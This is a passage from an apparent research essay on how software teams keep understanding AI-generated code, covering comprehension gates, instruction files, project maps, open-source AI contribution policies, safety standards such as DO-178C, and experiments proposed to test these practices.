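| Average building time | 88 min | 48 min | 65 min |
| Average score on automated tests | 65% | 92% | 89% |
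| People who repaired the fault | 18 of 26 | 6 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The gate took about 16 minutes and seems to have prevented most of the loss. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from roughly 14 to 63 percentage points. A bigger problem is that the gate always included a question about how the code handled "state updates" (keeping the program's data and display in step), and the planted fault was in that handling. The gate may have prepared people for this fault rather than for faults in general. Participants also repaired the program right after building it, whereas professionals might have to do so months later.

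Another proposal is to keep each change small enough to review in one sitting. Icechunk, an open-source data storage project, asks contributors to discuss large AI-assisted changes before making them, and its maintainers may close any that are too big to review properly. Splitting up a change means more reviews and more waiting. It can also hide a problem that shows only when the pieces are read together, as with the small fixes for nested queries that DataFusion's maintainers stopped accepting. Someone therefore has to review a series of changes as a whole from time to time.

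Rotating ownership puts different people in charge of each part of a system in turn. It should raise the truck factor but slow work while each new owner learns. One turn may not be enough to keep people familiar with the code. Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues estimated a rate of forgetting for files edited on a single day, and at that rate people would have about 6% of their familiarity left after six months. Longer turns and return visits should help, but nobody has tested how long the turns should be or how often people should return.

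Some developers also set aside work to do without AI. Seven of the participants Oertel and colleagues interviewed avoid language models on hobby projects or when learning something new. This practice helps a team more when the work involves the team's own code. A developer at the bank who solves programming puzzles by hand every Friday keeps her skills but learns nothing about payments, whereas fixing a bug planted in a copy of the payments program would exercise both her skills and her knowledge of payments. Retyping generated code, which a few practitioners recommend, looks less promising, since it made no measurable difference in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

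### Written reasons and instruction files

A decision record is a short note on what a team decided, what else it considered and why. At the bank, it could be two sentences: "The retry reuses the original number because the network uses it to recognise duplicates. A new number could make the customer pay twice." The developer can write this in a minute once she knows the reason, but finding it may take an hour. An agent can write a plausible reason just as quickly, so the note is only useful if somebody has checked it. A specification similarly records what a whole feature must do, and tests or proofs can check the code against it.

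More text does not necessarily make code easier to understand. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users understood their game better when its main file had fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments. This is only a correlation, and good programmers may have asked for tidier code. But a comment that repeats what a line does adds reading without explaining why the line is there.

Instruction files are written mainly for agents. The one for Apache DataFusion links to the project's documentation and lists the checks that must pass before an agent commits anything. Such rules can improve an agent's code even if no person learns anything from them.

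Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, looked for this effect by reanalysing the open-source projects in Agarwal and colleagues' earlier study of coding agents. They separated projects that had committed instruction files or other AI configuration from those that had not. These are the results for projects where an agent was the first AI tool:

| Estimated effect of adopting an agent | No AI files | AI files |
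|---|---|---|
| Cognitive complexity | +52.7% | +26.7% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +24.1% | +14.0% |
| Density of duplicated lines | +15.4% | +14.2% |
| Commits | +37.6% | +27.5% |
| Lines added | +48.1% | +68.7% |

Complexity rose about half as much in projects with the files as in projects without them, but the difference could be due to chance. If the two published estimates are treated as independent, a rough 95% interval for complexity without the files runs from 8% lower to 59% higher than with them.

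The files may also not be the cause. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that teams that write them may review more strictly or use better models. Only 3.8% of the projects with files in this comparison had committed one before the month they adopted an agent. The rest added their first file that month or later. The study recorded whether a file existed but not its quality. In a separate sample of company projects, teams never changed 73.8% of their AI files after committing them, so some could become outdated, like the wiki page that misled an engineer at Amazon.

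Even if the files keep code simpler, the study did not measure how well anyone understood it. People may have had more code to learn in the projects with files, because the estimated growth in added lines was larger there.

### Quizzes, maps and explanations

Coding tools could teach developers about the code as they generate it. Claude Code has one mode that explains its choices and another that leaves small pieces for the developer to write. Some practitioners have their agents quiz them, and the code isn't committed until they can explain it. Latif and colleagues propose a tool that would mark which parts of a change follow a team's conventions and which are new, so that reviewers know where to read closely. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, nobody has evaluated whether the two Claude Code modes or ChatGPT's similar study mode close the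 gap in understanding.

Willison (2026), a programmer who admits to getting lost in projects whose AI-written features he never reviewed, suggests asking the agent for an interactive explanation of its code. He also passes on a tip to request two versions of every plan, a technical one for the agent and an essay for the human. Others have AI make video walkthroughs. These are easy to produce, but people who watch an animation of a payment moving through a program may feel that they understand it even when they couldn't predict what a change would do. A quiz gives them a chance to test their understanding.

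The best-studied of these tools is the live project map that Chou and colleagues tested. It shows up to eight parts of a program as cards joined by labelled arrows, and highlights the parts an agent has just changed. Developers can click on a card for detail. In the test, sixteen developers, eight with the map and eight without, used an agent to make three successive additions to a Python text-formatting library, then answered questions about the result. While answering, all of them could read the code, and those with the map could also use the map.

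Participants' median score on questions about the features they had just built was 6 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without. Both scores are surprisingly low for people who had the code in front of them, though the questions may have been hard. The two groups earned the same total of 44 points, but the map group got 37 for explaining how parts were related and 7 for locating code, while the other group got 27 and 17. Knowing the relationships is probably more useful for repair, because a developer can search for a location.

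Developers without the map also slowed down by a median of 4.5 minutes after the first task, while those with it slowed by 0.4 minutes. Chou and colleagues had not planned that comparison, and with eight people in each group, all these differences are uncertain. Since the map stayed open during the test, people may have read relationships off it instead of remembering them. Being able to look them up would still be useful in an outage if the map were accurate and available. Even with the map, all eight people who used it admitted accepting some of the agent's changes without really checking them.

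### Rules at important projects

Some open-source projects now have explicit rules for AI-assisted contributions. The LLVM project, which develops tools for building compilers, lets contributors use AI but requires them to read everything it generates before asking for a review and to be able to answer questions about it. It recommends that they write the description of the change themselves. AI agents may not post or act in the project's online spaces without human approval. Contributors also may not use AI on issues labelled "good first issue", because those exist to teach newcomers the codebase. This rule directly protects the supply of future maintainers, though it means the project forgoes some quick fixes.

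Apache DataFusion accepts AI-assisted changes with "meaningful, task-specific human supervision" but not work from fully autonomous agents. An earlier, more specific wording required contributors to understand the core ideas "end-to-end" and defend them, but let them admit that they did not fully understand some details. This is a sensible compromise because reviewers learn where to look and contributors have one less reason to bluff. The *AI Policy* of Asterisk, a telephone software project, is stricter and allows people to submit only changes they could debug themselves. According to *Vibe Coding*, the Rust programming language project bans "vibecoded" contributions altogether.

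The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Its *AI Coding Assistants* page requires a person to review all AI-generated code, sign it and take full responsibility for it. An AI agent may not sign. If an agent finds a bug, it must try to reproduce the fault, write a fix and state what it couldn't test. The page does not explicitly require the person to be able to explain the code, though reviewers can ask for an explanation.

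An earlier version also asked contributors to label patches made with AI. When Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, proposed a simpler label in July, someone in the discussion mentioned a maintainer who was already removing the labels before accepting patches. In October, kernel developers agreed to drop the requirement. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, opposes banning AI tools, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026).

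Maintainers still want contributors to explain how they made a patch, but in the message that accompanies it rather than in the permanent history. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that this will make it hard to tell whether AI-written code caused a later defect. Without a label in the history, researchers will also find it harder to learn whether AI-written kernel code takes longer to repair, though a label wouldn't make anyone understand the code.

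### Safety standards and the law

Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have long had to show why their code exists. Under the aviation standard DO-178C, developers of the more critical software must trace each requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it, and trace the code back to a requirement. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do much of the checking. Developers may skip these checks on code written by a tool only if they have first shown that the tool is reliable enough, a process called qualification.

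The car standard ISO 26262 requires similar tracing for safety requirements. The medical standard IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to link requirements, tests and risk controls, and to keep more detailed design records for the most dangerous software. It also has a category for "software of unknown provenance", which includes components without adequate development records. Manufacturers may use such components, but for higher-risk software they must specify what the components need to do and review their known faults.

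At the bank, tracing would link the line that reuses the identification number to the requirement that customers pay only once, so a new colleague who wanted to change the line would see what it protects. Keeping the links current takes a lot of work because people have to update them whenever the requirements or the code change. Agents could do much of this work, but then the links might be complete without anyone having thought about them. The standards make understanding easier to recover and require people to check the evidence, but they do not test whether a particular engineer could explain the code during a failure.

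The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers must assess risks, keep technical documentation, list at least their products' direct dependencies, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Since September 2026 they have also had to give early warning of actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours, and most of the other duties apply from December 2027. The act doesn't require anyone to understand the source code, but it gives manufacturers a reason to keep people or tools that can repair it. It generally doesn't cover a payments program that a bank writes for its own use. The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI systems can understand those systems' abilities and limits, which is different from understanding code an AI has written.

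### A gate under deadline pressure

Suppose the bank requires the author of every change to write down what it does, why, and how it could fail, and a colleague must accept the answer before the change can proceed. In a quiet week, the developer spends 20 minutes answering these questions about an agent's retry code and discovers that it could cause duplicate payments. Her colleague spends another ten minutes reviewing her answer.

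The clearing network announces a new message format that takes effect on Monday. The team has 15 agent-written changes to merge by Friday, and answering the gate's questions for all of them would take seven and a half hours. The developer pastes the questions into the agent, which answers that the retry handles temporary failures and reuses the original number to prevent duplicates. The answer is correct and better written than hers would have been. Her colleague approves it, as he would have if she had worked it out herself, but neither of them has learned anything. All 15 changes are recorded as passed, so their manager concludes that the gate works and takes almost no time. Seven months later, the engineer on call phones the developer, who can't explain the code without asking the agent.

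In an open-source mailing-list exchange, one developer complained about contributors who didn't understand their generated code and, when asked about it, replied with more incorrect commentary from the model. Andrew (2026) responded that this had happened in DataFusion too. Those contributors were caught because their answers were wrong. As models improve, more of the answers will be right, so written explanations will reveal less about whether contributors understand their code.

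The reviewer could instead ask a question in conversation, such as what happens if the network is down for an hour. A spoken answer is harder to fake, but the conversation takes two people's time at once and works only if the reviewer knows enough to choose a good question. It may also be unfair to people who understand the code but explain it badly on the spot or in a second language.

The extra time is harder to avoid. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, the gate took 16 more minutes per person and enabled 38 more people in every hundred to repair the fault, or about 43 minutes for each additional successful repair. If only one program in twenty needed such a repair, that figure would rise to about 14 hours, which would be worth spending on a payments network but probably not on a tool that formats internal reports. The team also has to find those hours before its deadline, even though the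 benefit may go to a different engineer next year or to nobody.

A company can set review requirements itself instead of leaving them to each team. *Vibe Coding* describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon, which required two-person review and formal documentation and approval for changes to around 335 critical systems. Limiting the rule to critical systems limits the extra work, and managers can extend deadlines if reviews take longer. If they don't, both reviewers may only skim the change.

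### How to test the remedies

Most of these practices would be fairly easy to test, at least on a small scale. Researchers could reuse the faults that Oertel and colleagues planted, but wait three months and give the test without warning or access to AI.

| Practice | What to assign at random | What to measure later |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension gate | No gate, written explanations or live questions | Whether authors can predict the effect of a new change |
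| Rotating ownership | Which parts of a system change owner | How many team members can repair a fault in each part |
| Decision records and instruction files | Which projects get them before agents arrive | How long a newcomer needs to make a safe change |
| Project map | Who works with the map | Whether people can explain interactions with and without it |

In an experiment, it would be better to assign gates to whole teams than to single changes, because a developer who studies one change may then understand the next. Assigning gates by team requires more participants. Even if individuals worked separately, detecting a rise in successful repairs from 50% to 65% would take about 170 people in each group, several times as many as in the studies of the gate and the map.

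Researchers should measure how much time each practice takes and how often people evade it. A required check that works for volunteers in a two-hour session may fail in a company, so part of the test should run through a real release deadline. Teams could test their ability to repair their system by practising on a copy with a fault that going back to the previous release doesn't fix.
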